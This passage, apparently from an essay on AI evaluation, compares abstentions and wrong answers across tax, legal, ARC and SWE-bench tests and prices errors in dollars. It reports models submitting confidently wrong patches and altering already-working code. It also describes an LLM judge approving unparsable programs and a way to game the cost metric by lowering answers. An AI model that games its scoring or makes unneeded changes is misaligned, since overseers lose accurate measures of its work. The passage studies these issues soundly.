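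After larger-scale training, which included 100,000 extra examples for direct prediction alone, the programs solved 38% of 400 validation puzzles and direct prediction solved 43%. A combined system, which used direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples, solved 56.75%, so at most about 24% of the puzzles were solved by both methods. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a public competition. The best entries using only one method scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from combining the two, though these scores are now dated.

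Abstentions are also more informative on ARC than on SARA. The program-writing model abstains when none of its programs, up to 20,000 per puzzle, reproduces the example grids. Reproducing them tests a program's logic, and in an analysis of the smaller models, only about 9% of the programs that passed this test then gave a wrong grid. SARA questions come with no such examples, so a tax program can run without its logic having been tested in this way.

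## What the split reveals about a model

Two models that each answer 40 of 100 tax questions correctly may need very different repairs. Suppose one abstains on 55 questions and gives 5 wrong amounts, while the other abstains on 5 and gives 55 wrong amounts. Most of the first model's failures probably occur somewhere between the text it writes and the amount that reaches the scorer. The second model's programs usually run and its answers are usually readable, so its failures are more likely to come from errors in the law, the facts or the arithmetic. The counts alone don't identify the specific cause in either case.

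A program can fail to produce a usable answer for at least four reasons, which call for different checks:

| Cause | Typical sign | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The solver reports an error at a particular line | Repair the line, run the program and score the result |
| Output format | The program runs but prints a sentence instead of an amount | Read the printed text and correct the prompt or the parser |
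| Time limit | The solver stops before printing anything | Run the program again with a longer limit |
| Misunderstanding of the task | The program leaves out a rule it needs, or computes something else | Compare the program with the rules and the question |

The results of the repaired programs also show whether the abstentions mostly spared the user errors or cost the model correct answers.

When the error count is high, evaluators need to read the programs that ran, or the reasoning behind direct answers, to find the step that went wrong. Asking the same question several times also helps, because an error that recurs is probably not a slip. If several models make the same error, the test itself may be flawed.

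### Seventy thousand programs that do not parse

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, November 2026) describes an extreme case of failure by syntax. It repeats an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 Python problems. The versions are the base model, one trained further with rewards for passing tests, and one trained further with rewards from a larger model that judged the code by reading it. In the earlier evaluation, Python's parser rejected about 0.4% of the answers from each version.

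Fetanat then generated 128 new answers per problem, or 53,888 per version. The base model produced 216 unparsable answers, still 0.4%. The version trained on tests produced 33,972 (63%), and the version trained on the judge's verdicts produced 36,051 (67%).

Over 98% of the trained versions' failures were bracket errors, usually an extra closing bracket as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Only 26 of the base model's 216 failures were bracket errors. Such a uniform error suggests a single fault, and Fetanat ruled out two possible causes. A length limit would have cut programs short and left brackets open, but only one of the 36,051 samples looked like that. The code-extraction script was not the cause either, because accepting any code block that parsed raised the share of valid answers only from 33.10% to 33.12%.

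The cause remains unknown. The base model came from a public source and the trained versions from local files, so a damaged file or a loading fault could be responsible. The training is an unlikely cause because the trained versions gave hardly any invalid answers in the original run, though anyone who saw only the second run would probably have blamed the training.

Dividing the share of samples that pass the tests by the share that parse shows where the loss occurred:

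| Version | Samples that parse | Samples that pass the tests | Passes among those that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.6% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| Trained on tests | 37.0% | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 11.4% | 34.5% |

The trained versions passed the tests about a third as often as the base model, but the difference disappeared among samples that parsed. This does not prove that the trained versions were otherwise as good, because the programs that parsed may have been for easier problems. The version trained on the judge's verdicts had no valid answer to 105 of the 421 problems, and its invalid answers were longer than its valid ones, with a median of 298 characters against 181. Deleting the surplus brackets and rerunning the tests would be a better check.

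A judge that only reads code can miss this kind of damage. The larger model approved 61% of the unparsable answers from the version trained on its verdicts. For that version, the chance that the larger model would approve at least one of 32 attempts at a problem fell only from 96.7% to 94.0% between the two runs. In a separate experiment, Fetanat inserted an extra bracket into nearly all of the base model's answers. None of the altered programs could run, but the same measure was still 91.9%.

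The right column of the table also understates what the base model can do. MBPP, which supplied 257 of the problems, does not specify a function name, but its tests call the function by a particular name, so a correct program fails if its function is named differently. When Fetanat put the names in the prompts and generated new answers, the share of MBPP problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%. Misnamed code parses and looks like a wrong answer, so a developer who trusted the error count might have tried to improve the model's programming instead of the prompt.

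### Errors that survive every attempt

On DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues looked at the hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time they wrote a program. They compared the failed programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors into four types:

- Wrong rule: the program applies the wrong statute, subsection or fee schedule.
- Wrong fact: the rule is right, but the program misstates the case, for example a person's filing status.
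- Arithmetic: the rule and the facts are right, but a calculation or threshold is wrong.
- Programming bug: the error concerns the Prolog code and not the reasoning.

The table gives the share of each type, in per cent, with and without worked programs in the prompt.

| Questions | Worked programs | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Arithmetic | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | Yes | 31 | 42 | 22 | 6 |
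| Tax amounts | No | 35 | 52 | 13 | 0 |
| Tax, yes-or-no | Yes | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax, yes-or-no | No | 47 | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Baggage fees | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Baggage fees | No | 12 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
| Housing | Yes | 96.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Housing | No | 93.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Immigration | Yes | 42.6 | 11.5 | 0 | 42.3 |
| Immigration | No | 77.3 | 0 | 0 | 22.7 |

(The published shares for immigration with worked programs add up to only 96.4%.)

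The main problem differs by area. On tax questions, the models often found the right rule but got the facts of the case wrong. On housing law, they almost always applied the wrong rule. On baggage fees, the errors were mostly arithmetic. The solver calculates whatever the program specifies, so these are cases where the model wrote a wrong formula or threshold, or failed to find the cheapest choice of free bags.

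These shares cover only persistent errors. If 30% of a model's programs crashed at random, all four attempts at the same case would crash less than 1% of the time, so the tally would leave out nearly all of these crashes. It therefore can't show that syntax errors are rare on tax questions. Some rows may also rest on very few cases. With worked programs, o3 got 90.8% of the baggage fees right, so it failed all three attempts on at most about seven of the 80 questions.

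The definitions also hide some errors. An error counts as a wrong fact only if the rule is right, and as an arithmetic error only if both the rule and the facts are right. A program with a wrong rule and a wrong fact therefore appears only under "wrong rule", even though correcting the rule would not be enough to get the right answer.

Programs for immigration appeals have by far the most bugs, and the way Prolog treats missing information may be part of the reason. SWI-Prolog treats a condition it cannot prove as false if the program defines that condition somewhere, and otherwise reports an error. Appeals often depend on evidence that nobody submitted. A model might write a rule that requires good faith, find nothing about good faith in the record, and leave the condition undefined. The program would then stop with an error, even though treating the condition as false might have led to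 the correct verdict of dismissal. Declaring every condition in advance would prevent these errors without making the model any better at law.

### What a running program proves

A program that runs is well formed, but it may still apply the wrong rule. One appeal in the benchmark concerns a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national would appear when immigration officials asked. The officials declared the bond breached when the person did not appear. The appeal argued that an official notice was defective because it gave no time or place for the hearing. The reference program contains a rule that this defect is no defence, and the rule's only conditions are that the defect exists and that the appeal relies on it. Writing the rule into the program therefore settled the legal question, and the solver would also have run the opposite rule.

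A correct answer can also come from a poor rule, especially when there are only two possible answers. One housing question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the reference answer is yes. The statute in the prompt allows such a case to start in municipal court only in districts where the district court is not operating. The rule in the reference program omits this condition and only checks whether some statute gives municipal courts jurisdiction over these cases. A model that applied the condition and answered no would be marked wrong, and the comparison with the reference program might well classify its error as a wrong rule. Some of the 97% in the housing row could be disagreements of this kind.

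An amount is harder to guess correctly than a yes-or-no answer. If a system does well on yes-or-no questions but badly on amounts from the same statutes, some of the programs behind its correct yes-or-no answers are worth reading.

### A score too low for guessing

On the 28 hard immigration appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 was 7.2 with direct answers and about 63 with programs, whether or not the prompt included examples. Always naming the same verdict would score 33.3, so the 7.2 needs some explanation other than ignorance of immigration law, and the gap may be weaker evidence for writing programs than it appears.

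Dou and colleagues scored 112 direct answers, four for each of 28 appeals. A macro-F1 of 7.2 means that about 8 of the answers were correct, the equivalent of two appeals. Someone tossing a coin for each appeal would do that badly less than twice in a million tries. If the model had confused the two verdicts, for example by taking "accepted" to mean that the original decision stands, it would have judged about 93% of the appeals correctly under the wrong labels, but the best score of any general-purpose model was 71.5.

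Unusable replies are a much more likely explanation, because the scorer records each one as the wrong verdict. If half of Claude's usable answers were correct, about 16 of its 112 replies were usable and the other 86% were abstentions. If its usable answers were as accurate as the best model's, about 90% of its replies were abstentions. The unusable replies may have been refusals, verdicts the scorer did not recognise, such as "remanded", or clear answers in the wrong format, all of which receive the same score.

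The paper's charts do not resolve this question. One chart divides the immigration outputs into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but it prints no values. Its caption describes abstentions as Prolog timeouts or crashes, which cannot happen in direct answering, so it is unclear how the chart treats a direct answer that the scorer could not parse. Counting the unparsable replies, or reading ten of them, would resolve this.

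The other models' scores are a better guide to what Claude might have scored. Six of the other seven general-purpose models did better on immigration with direct answers than with programs written without examples. Claude's gain of 56 points therefore probably reflects a failure to read its direct answers, and is weak evidence that Prolog helps it with immigration law.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 10.3 on immigration with worked programs, which again suggests that most of its outputs were unusable. Fine-tuning it on the reference programs, then training it to prefer them over the base model's own attempts, raised the score to 45.7. On tax amounts, programs from every version were right at most about 6% of the time. Dou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves classification but not numeric reasoning.

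The results would look much the same if training had mainly taught the model to write programs that run. A program that runs but answers at random is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. After training, the model's highest macro-F1 with programs on any of the three yes-or-no tasks was 54.0, hardly better than guessing on a balanced set. Baggage fees are better evidence of a real improvement, because random answers would almost never match the exact fee, and accuracy with worked programs rose from 15.9% to as much as 60.4%. Reporting coverage before and after training would show how much of each gain came from programs that no longer crash.

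### Missing answers in long attempts

Abstentions can also be mistaken for overconfidence. In *DAR*, the June 2026 study in which models search the statutes themselves, Dou and colleagues suggest that the extra turns led weaker models to "longer, more confident wrong answers". But their accuracy figures count missing answers as errors, so missing answers might explain the weaker models' lower accuracy instead.

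An appendix gives the number of failed outputs for each harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The open models are those from the Qwen and Kimi families:

| Harness | Open models, failed outputs | Proprietary models, failed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Codex | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 27.8% | 1.7% |

With Terminus-2, most of the failures must have been wrong answers. The open models got only about 1% of the baggage-fee questions right, and these make up 80 of the 173 questions. If every question had the same number of attempts, failed outputs could account for at most 8% of the baggage attempts, even if they all occurred there. About nine in ten baggage attempts therefore ended in a usable but wrong amount.

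Terminus-KIRA, a modified version of Terminus-2 that discourages models from submitting too early, had far more failed outputs, enough to account for every tax amount the open models missed. The appendix doesn't break these failures down by task or model, so the sharp fall in Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on tax amounts could be due to wrong answers, timeouts or both. Whether a model finishes in time depends partly on the computers that run it, so Dou and colleagues conclude in the appendix that the time limit interacts more with a model's speed than with its ability. Rerunning the timed-out attempts with an hour each would show how much the limit had lowered accuracy.

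The evidence that the answers were longer and more confident is weaker. Qwen3.5-122B used an average of 401,000 tokens per attempt with Terminus-2, and Qwen3-235B used 303,000, roughly four times as many as the leading models. But the harness adds the output of each command to the input for the next turn, so the total counts much of the same text repeatedly. The totals are therefore evidence of long attempts but not of long answers. The study also did not measure confidence, for example by asking the models how sure they were. "More wrong answers after long attempts" is a fair summary of the Terminus-2 results, but for Terminus-KIRA even the increase in wrong answers is uncertain.

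Comparing question types can help explain a drop in scores when nobody has counted the failed outputs. Dou and colleagues also tried Recursive Language Models, a setup in which a model passes parts of the work to copies of itself. With this setup, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 54% to 11% on tax amounts and from 86% to 13% on baggage fees, but its macro-F1 on yes-or-no tax questions barely changed, from 70.0 to 68.3. Widespread crashes or garbled replies would probably have lowered all three scores, so the fault is more likely to be specific to amounts. It could be in the calculation or in how the setup returns numbers, and reading a few of the final answers should show which.

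### The same wrong fix five times

A model that almost never abstains can still be wrong most of the time. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python software, and ran each model five times on every task. A run could end with a patch, which is a proposed change to the code, or with nothing. The project's own tests then determined whether the patch had resolved the bug. Dividing the share of runs that resolved the bug by the share that submitted a patch gives selective accuracy:

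| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that resolved the bug | Selective accuracy | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs but resolved the bug in only 44% of them. Someone who checked only whether it submitted a patch would have seen no failures. Gemini submitted patches least often but resolved more bugs than GPT-5, and its patches were about as reliable as Claude's.

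Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure when a model submits a patch in all five runs and none of them works. These tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another. On a measure of shared code, where 1 means identical vocabulary, GPT-5's wrong patches averaged 0.36 within a task and 0.05 across tasks. This suggests that the model misread the bug report in much the same way each time.

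In one of these tasks, the Astropy software converted a certain kind of array to another type without notifying the user. The correct fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept it and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs. Checking whether a model's answers agree across runs would not have exposed this error, because a model can misread a task the same way every time.

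Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. Mehta uses the term "interpretation traps" for tasks that mislead several models, where the obvious reading of the report points away from the real fix. Some of the eight might instead have tests that require something that is not in the report, as MBPP's tests do with function names. A person would have to compare the report with the tests to tell the difference.

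Asking the models to be more careful made little difference. When Mehta told GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing, it resolved 46.0% of runs, up from 44.4% without the instruction. When told to write a failing test first, it resolved 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. A model that has misread a bug report can restate its misreading or write a test based on it.

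At least some of Gemini's missing patches were failed outputs rather than decisions to abstain, although Mehta describes them as honest failures because nobody would mistake a missing patch for a fix. On one task in the plotting library Matplotlib, Gemini repeated the same search and reading commands until it reached the limit of 250 steps, and it did this in all five runs without ever editing the code. A simple script that looks for repeated sequences of three commands caught every task on which Gemini never submitted a patch, so a developer could stop such runs early or restart them with a different prompt.

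Mehta also tested whether the models would leave working code alone. In ten tasks, the bug was already fixed before the model received the original report, so an empty patch counts as a correct answer rather than an abstention. All four models changed the working code in most of their 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, returning an empty patch in 40% of its runs, although it had submitted a change every time the bug was real. It can therefore sometimes recognise that no change is needed, but this did not help it recognise when its own patch was wrong.

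## Putting a price on wrong answers and abstentions

A fixed penalty λ deducts the same number of points whether a tax bill is $2 or $200,000 too high. *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) instead estimates the dollar cost of each outcome on SARA's amount questions.

### The break-even price

If *y* is the correct tax and *ŷ* the amount the system gives, a single case costs

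$$\begin{cases}\hat{y}-y & \text{if the amount is too high}\\ 0.2\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y-\hat{y}>\max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1y)\\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains}\\ \$0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average over all 100 cases is the break-even price. Jurayj and colleagues imagine a company that charges a flat fee per customer, pays for its system's mistakes, and sends the customer to a tax expert when the system abstains. The break-even price is the lowest fee at which this company would not lose money. It excludes the cost of running the models, which is under $1 per question.

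The second line of the formula comes from American law. The United States Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2021) adds 20% to an underpayment if the understatement is "substantial", meaning more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. Alice, from the first section, owes $68,844, so the limit in her case is $6,884:

| Amount given | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $68,844 | None | $0 |
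| $70,648, counting the unemployment tax twice | $1,804 too high | $1,804 |
| $67,040, leaving out the unemployment tax | $1,804 too low | $0 |
| $1,804, leaving out the income tax | $67,040 too low | $13,408 |
| No usable answer | – | $270 |

A system that always abstains therefore costs $270. A system that always answers $0 costs $16,227.11.

### Ranking by cost

The table compares the two routes when the models had to translate the statutes themselves. The last column gives the penalty above which programs score higher than direct answers.

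| Model | Correct, direct | Correct, programs | Price, direct | Price, programs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 | 75 | $6,431.84 | $47.43 | None needed |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | $299.11 | $122.72 | 2.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | $304.29 | $249.64 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | $532.84 | $228.89 | 0.43 |
| R1-70b | 43 | 2 | $1,257.03 | $266.10 | 0.73 |
| R1-32b | 38 | 1 | $505.25 | $278.70 | 0.62 |
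| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | $739.45 | $2,099.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-32b | 13 | 2 | $3,051.64 | $490.34 | 0.16 |
| Llama-70b | 9 | 1 | $1,065.90 | $252,027.73 | 0.17 |

GPT-5's direct answers had the highest end-to-end accuracy, but all nine models' direct answers cost more than abstaining on every question would have. R1-70b's programs produced only two correct amounts, yet they cost less than GPT-5's direct answers because they produced only one wrong amount. Programs cost less than direct answers for seven of the nine models.

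The penalty in the last column comes from the counts alone. If *c* and *w* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, programs overtake direct answers when

$$\lambda>\frac{c_{\text{direct}}-c_{\text{programs}}}{w_{\text{direct}}-w_{\text{programs}}}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and an incorrect answer loses points. With GPT-5, program synthesis gives 23 fewer correct answers than direct answering and 11 fewer incorrect ones, so the two methods score the same when the penalty for an incorrect answer is 23/11, or about 2.1 points. With o3, program synthesis gives more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, so it scores higher at any penalty.

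Overtaking direct answers is not always worth much. For the last four models in the table, both routes score below zero at the point where they tie, so a system that always abstained would beat both. The four strongest models score as follows at different penalties, with direct answers first and programs second:

| Penalty | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 / 75 | 76 / 53 | 74 / 38 | 48 / 39 |
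| 1 | 12 / 60 | 52 / 40 | 48 / 28 | −4 / 8 |
| 2 | −32 / 45 | 28 / 27 | 22 / 18 | −56 / −23 |
| 3 | −76 / 30 | 4 / 14 | −4 / 8 | −108 / −54 |
| 5 | −164 / 0 | −44 / −12 | −56 / −12 | −212 / −116 |

GPT-5's direct answers lead the whole table only when errors are almost free. At any penalty above 1/9, o3's programs score higher.

Penalties and prices are two scales for the same thing if all errors cost the same. Suppose each error costs *E* dollars and each abstention *A* dollars. A correct answer then saves *A* compared with abstaining, and an error costs *E* − *A* more than abstaining, so the penalty is

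$$\lambda=\frac{E-A}{A}=\frac{E}{A}-1$$

With *A* at $270, GPT-5's direct answers and programs cost the same overall when an error costs about $835. Its wrong direct answers actually cost $1,246 on average and its wrong programs $238, so programs are cheaper by more than the counts suggest.

### A few large errors

Llama-70b and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 43 programs that gave wrong amounts, but Llama's break-even price is 120 times as high. Llama's errors add up to about $25 million. Reporting every tax on SARA as zero would cost only $1.6 million, so nearly all of Llama's total must come from overstatements, unless some of its programs printed negative amounts. The formula therefore gives the most weight to overstatements of millions of dollars, which a taxpayer or a simple check for implausible amounts would be most likely to catch.

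The 90% confidence interval for Llama's price is $252,027.73 ± $414,049.97. It extends far below zero, although no outcome has a negative cost, because a symmetric interval poorly describes an average that depends on a few huge values. Some of the more plausible prices are also uncertain. GPT-5's direct answers cost $299.11 ± $288.41 and its programs $122.72 ± $29.21, so the intervals overlap, as they do for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. Among the four strongest models, only o3 shows a clear difference, with $6,431.84 ± $2,637.94 against $47.43 ± $22.16. Reporting each price with and without its largest error would show how much it depends on one case.

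Large errors also explain why the price can rise even when accuracy improves. With the hand-written statutes and worked examples, R1-32b gave 46 more correct amounts but also 31 more wrong ones, and its price rose from $278.70 to $7,783.29. When Jurayj and colleagues picked the worked examples at random instead of using ones that resembled the case at hand, GPT-4.1's errors tripled from 8 to 24, but its price rose 22-fold, from $247.99 to $5,459.25.

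Some newer models make smaller errors. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 SARA cases, having them answer directly. In one run, GPT-5 mini was within 1% of the correct tax on 87.9% of the cases and within 20% on all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not reason step by step in this test, was within 20% on only 31.9%. The paper's main measure counts an amount within 10% as correct. An answer $6,000 too high in Alice's case would therefore count as correct, but it would add $6,000 to the break-even calculation.

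### Understatements that cost nothing

The formula also assigns no cost to some large errors. In the SARA case that Blair-Stanek and colleagues recognised in OpenAI's demonstration, the correct tax is $10,598. An answer of $5,598, little more than half that amount, would cost nothing. If a system tended to overstate tax, its developer could lower its price by subtracting up to $5,000 from every answer. This would shrink the overstatements, and the answers that had been correct would become wrong but still cost nothing.

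A real taxpayer would have less protection, because the United States Code also imposes the 20% penalty for negligence, whatever the amount underpaid. Negligence includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the law. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an AI system might count as negligence, but assume that it does not. If it did, leaving out Alice's unemployment tax would cost $361. According to *Accuracy-related penalty*, a guidance page from the IRS, the American tax authority also charges interest on penalties, which the formula leaves out. The formula overstates the loss from overpaying, however, because it treats the money as lost for good, although a taxpayer who notices in time can claim it back.

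Understatements that incurred no charge probably explain the lowest price in the study, $15.78 per case, which GPT-5 achieved with the hand-written statutes and worked examples. Its five abstentions account for $13.50 of it. Its nine wrong amounts cost only $228 in total, or $2.28 per case across all 100 cases.

The text of Jurayj and colleagues' paper attributes this price to a system that accepts an answer only if two independent attempts agree, but the results table gives $15.78 for a single attempt and $29.28 for the two-attempt check. The table must be right, because ten abstentions alone would cost $27 per case. The claim that the system would save the average taxpayer over 90% of filing costs holds only for the single attempt, since a price of $29.28 would save 89%.

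With the check, GPT-5 gave three fewer wrong amounts and abstained five more times. Its price rose by $13.50, exactly the cost of the five extra abstentions, so the reduction in errors saved nothing. GPT-4.1 also gave three fewer wrong amounts, but its price fell from $247.99 to $40.08 because its error costs fell by more than $23,000. Judged by counts alone, the check helped GPT-5 more, since GPT-5 lost only two correct answers and GPT-4.1 lost six.

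Without the hand-written statutes, requiring two matching answers gave these prices:

| Model | Two direct answers | One direct answer and one program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $3,472.29 | $115.90 | $77.51 |
| GPT-5 | $218.64 | $138.30 | $180.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $94.20 | $170.10 | $241.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | $196.92 | $185.10 | $186.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $265.46 | $285.53 | $310.47 |

The check made direct answers cheaper for all five models, but it made programs more expensive for o3 and GPT-5, whose wrong amounts already cost little.

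### What an abstention costs

The $270 comes from a press release in which the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that the average American spends "$270 and 13 hours" filing taxes. The formula counts the money but not the hours. The Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2025) gives newer totals that work out to about $293 per return, or $540 if the taxpayer's time is included.

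At $540 per abstention, GPT-5's programs would cost about $215, still less than its direct answers. DeepSeek-R1's programs would cost $390, more than the $304 for its direct answers. DeepSeek-R1's direct answers become cheaper than its programs once an abstention costs more than about $375.

There are also reasons to use a lower figure. The notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, divides the 13 hours into five for keeping records, three for tax planning, four for completing and submitting forms, and one for everything else. A taxpayer also needs records to use an AI assistant, so an abstention wastes only part of that time.

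The $270 average also doesn't account for how hard the abstained cases are. According to the same notice, out-of-pocket costs average $160 for people without business income and $620 for people with it. That makes $270 too low for a system that abstains mostly on complicated returns, though the mix of cases matters less if its programs crash at random. SARA's invented taxpayers are also unusual. The price of always answering $0 implies that they owe at least $81,000 on average, so an ordinary filer's costs are probably a poor guide to what an expert would charge them.

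### Choosing a penalty without a tariff

Few tasks have a legal schedule of fines. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the most that the organisation using the system would pay to avoid one, and the price of an abstention in the same way. They estimate the first price for medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. A suit costs about $500,000, two thirds of suits follow a real error, and there is one suit per 100,000 diagnoses. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, the expected cost of an error is

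$$\$500{,}000\times\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx\$333$$

If referring the patient to a doctor costs $50, the penalty is 333/50 − 1, or about 5.7. The estimate covers only what a hospital might pay, and most patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis never sue, so a patient would choose a higher penalty.

It may be easier to ask people how sure they want to be before acting. Doctors already evaluate tests this way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at his threshold are 80 to 20, so he implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same calculation turns the answer threshold from the third section into a penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of assistants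 that look up documents before answering, starts from a target of 80% confidence, derives a penalty of 4, and reports the resulting score next to ordinary accuracy.

A single penalty is too crude if mistakes on some questions do more harm than on others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and the researchers converted these choices into a scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order correlated at 0.71 with one based on 25 people's judgments. That is good enough to distinguish a question about a drug dose from a trivia question, but it is little evidence of how many times worse a wrong dose is.

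Different kinds of abstention may also need different penalties. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on a set of tasks, in some of which the right decision was not to act. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the model took no critical action but gave no explanation. The study counts this as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. Giving these silent runs half credit hardly changed the model ranking, which had a correlation of 0.958 with the original. Full credit reduced the correlation to 0.809 and raised Kimi K2.5's main score by 24.1 points. On SARA, a crash and a clear "I don't know" both cost $270, although the second might tell the taxpayer what information is missing.

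Since any single price is debatable, Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating results for a range of prices, and note that the best model often stays the same over much of it. Lei and colleagues found this when they varied the penalty for a needless refusal and rescored the same responses from 20 models. With a correct answer worth 1 point, the ranking was nearly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4, and changed substantially from 16 upwards. In other comparisons, even a small change in the penalty can change which method leads. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a method that can abstain with a baseline. With one of its models, the baseline led 10.39 to 10.28 at a penalty of 0.25, and the new method led 6.59 to 6.47 at 0.5. Both leads are so small that it would be fairer to call the two methods equal in this range.

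Researchers who report results over a wide range of penalties can emphasise whichever part favours their own system, so they should choose the part that matters before seeing the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but bases its interpretation on a range fixed in advance, 0.05 to 0.30. Across that range, a missed cancer counts from 19 down to 2.3 times as much as an unnecessary referral. For a tax assistant, a researcher could fix a range of penalties in advance based on what local accountants charge and what typical errors cost.

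Rescoring old outputs assumes that the system would have given the same answers if it had known the penalty. This is roughly true for many models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the stated penalty was high, so their scores fell steeply as the penalty rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study by Kim and Jung in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose. For models like these, rescored results only show how the system performs when it hasn't been told the penalty, so a developer who plans to state the penalty in the prompt has to rerun the test at each penalty level.

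## Making a system abstain, and recovering failed answers

A program that crashes gives no answer, whether or not the answer would have been right. A developer who wants the system to abstain on doubtful questions has to add a check that responds to doubt. Reducing the number of abstentions requires repairing the failed outputs or finding the answers another way.

### Two attempts at the same question

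The simplest check is to ask each question twice, in independent runs, and accept an answer only if both runs produce it. Jurayj and colleagues tested this with five models on SARA's 100 amount questions. The two attempts could be direct answers, programs, or one of each, and the models had to translate the statutes themselves. The system abstained if the amounts differed or a program failed. The table lists correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, with selective accuracy in brackets.

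| Model | Two direct answers | One direct answer and one program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 / 17 / 42 (70.7%) | 52 / 10 / 38 (83.9%) | 65 / 9 / 26 (87.8%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 / 9 / 18 (89.0%) | 46 / 6 / 48 (88.5%) | 31 / 5 / 64 (86.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 / 12 / 22 (84.6%) | 34 / 3 / 63 (91.9%) | 17 / 4 / 79 (81.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 / 13 / 45 (76.4%) | 27 / 6 / 67 (81.8%) | 26 / 5 / 69 (83.9%) |
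| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 / 15 / 69 (51.6%) | 7 / 4 / 89 (63.6%) | 5 / 8 / 87 (38.5%) |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, accepting a direct answer only when a second one matched it gave higher coverage and selective accuracy than using a single program. GPT-5 covered 82 questions with 89.0% selective accuracy this way, compared with 66 questions and 80.3% using single programs. DeepSeek-R1 covered 78 questions with 84.6%, compared with 48 and 79.2%. The check requires a second call to the model but no solver. It also discards few correct answers. Compared with one direct answer, GPT-5 gave 15 fewer wrong amounts and only 3 fewer right ones.

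With o3, the single program did best by a wide margin, with 75 correct answers, 15 incorrect answers and 10 abstentions. An agreement check can only filter existing answers, and just 56% of o3's direct answers were correct. Its programs were correct more often, and using two programs instead of one raised selective accuracy from 83.3% to 87.8% but lowered coverage from 90% to 74%.

### Is a failed program a sign of doubt?

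These counts help to settle the first section's question of whether solver failures fall on the answers most likely to be wrong. The paper does not specify whether the mixed check reused the outputs from the single-attempt tests, but the counts are consistent with that. If it did, we can estimate how often a model could answer directly when its program had failed.

GPT-5 got 76 questions right directly. On 46 of them its program printed the same amount, so on the other 30 the program was wrong or failed. The program was wrong 13 times in all, but 6 of those wrong amounts matched a wrong direct answer, so at most 7 of the 30 belong there. That leaves between 23 and 30 right direct answers on the 34 questions where the program failed. The same steps give ranges for two other models:

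| Model | Failed programs | Direct answers right on those questions | Direct answers right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 | 0–40% | 58–62% |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 68–88% | 70–80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 63–77% | 71–85% |

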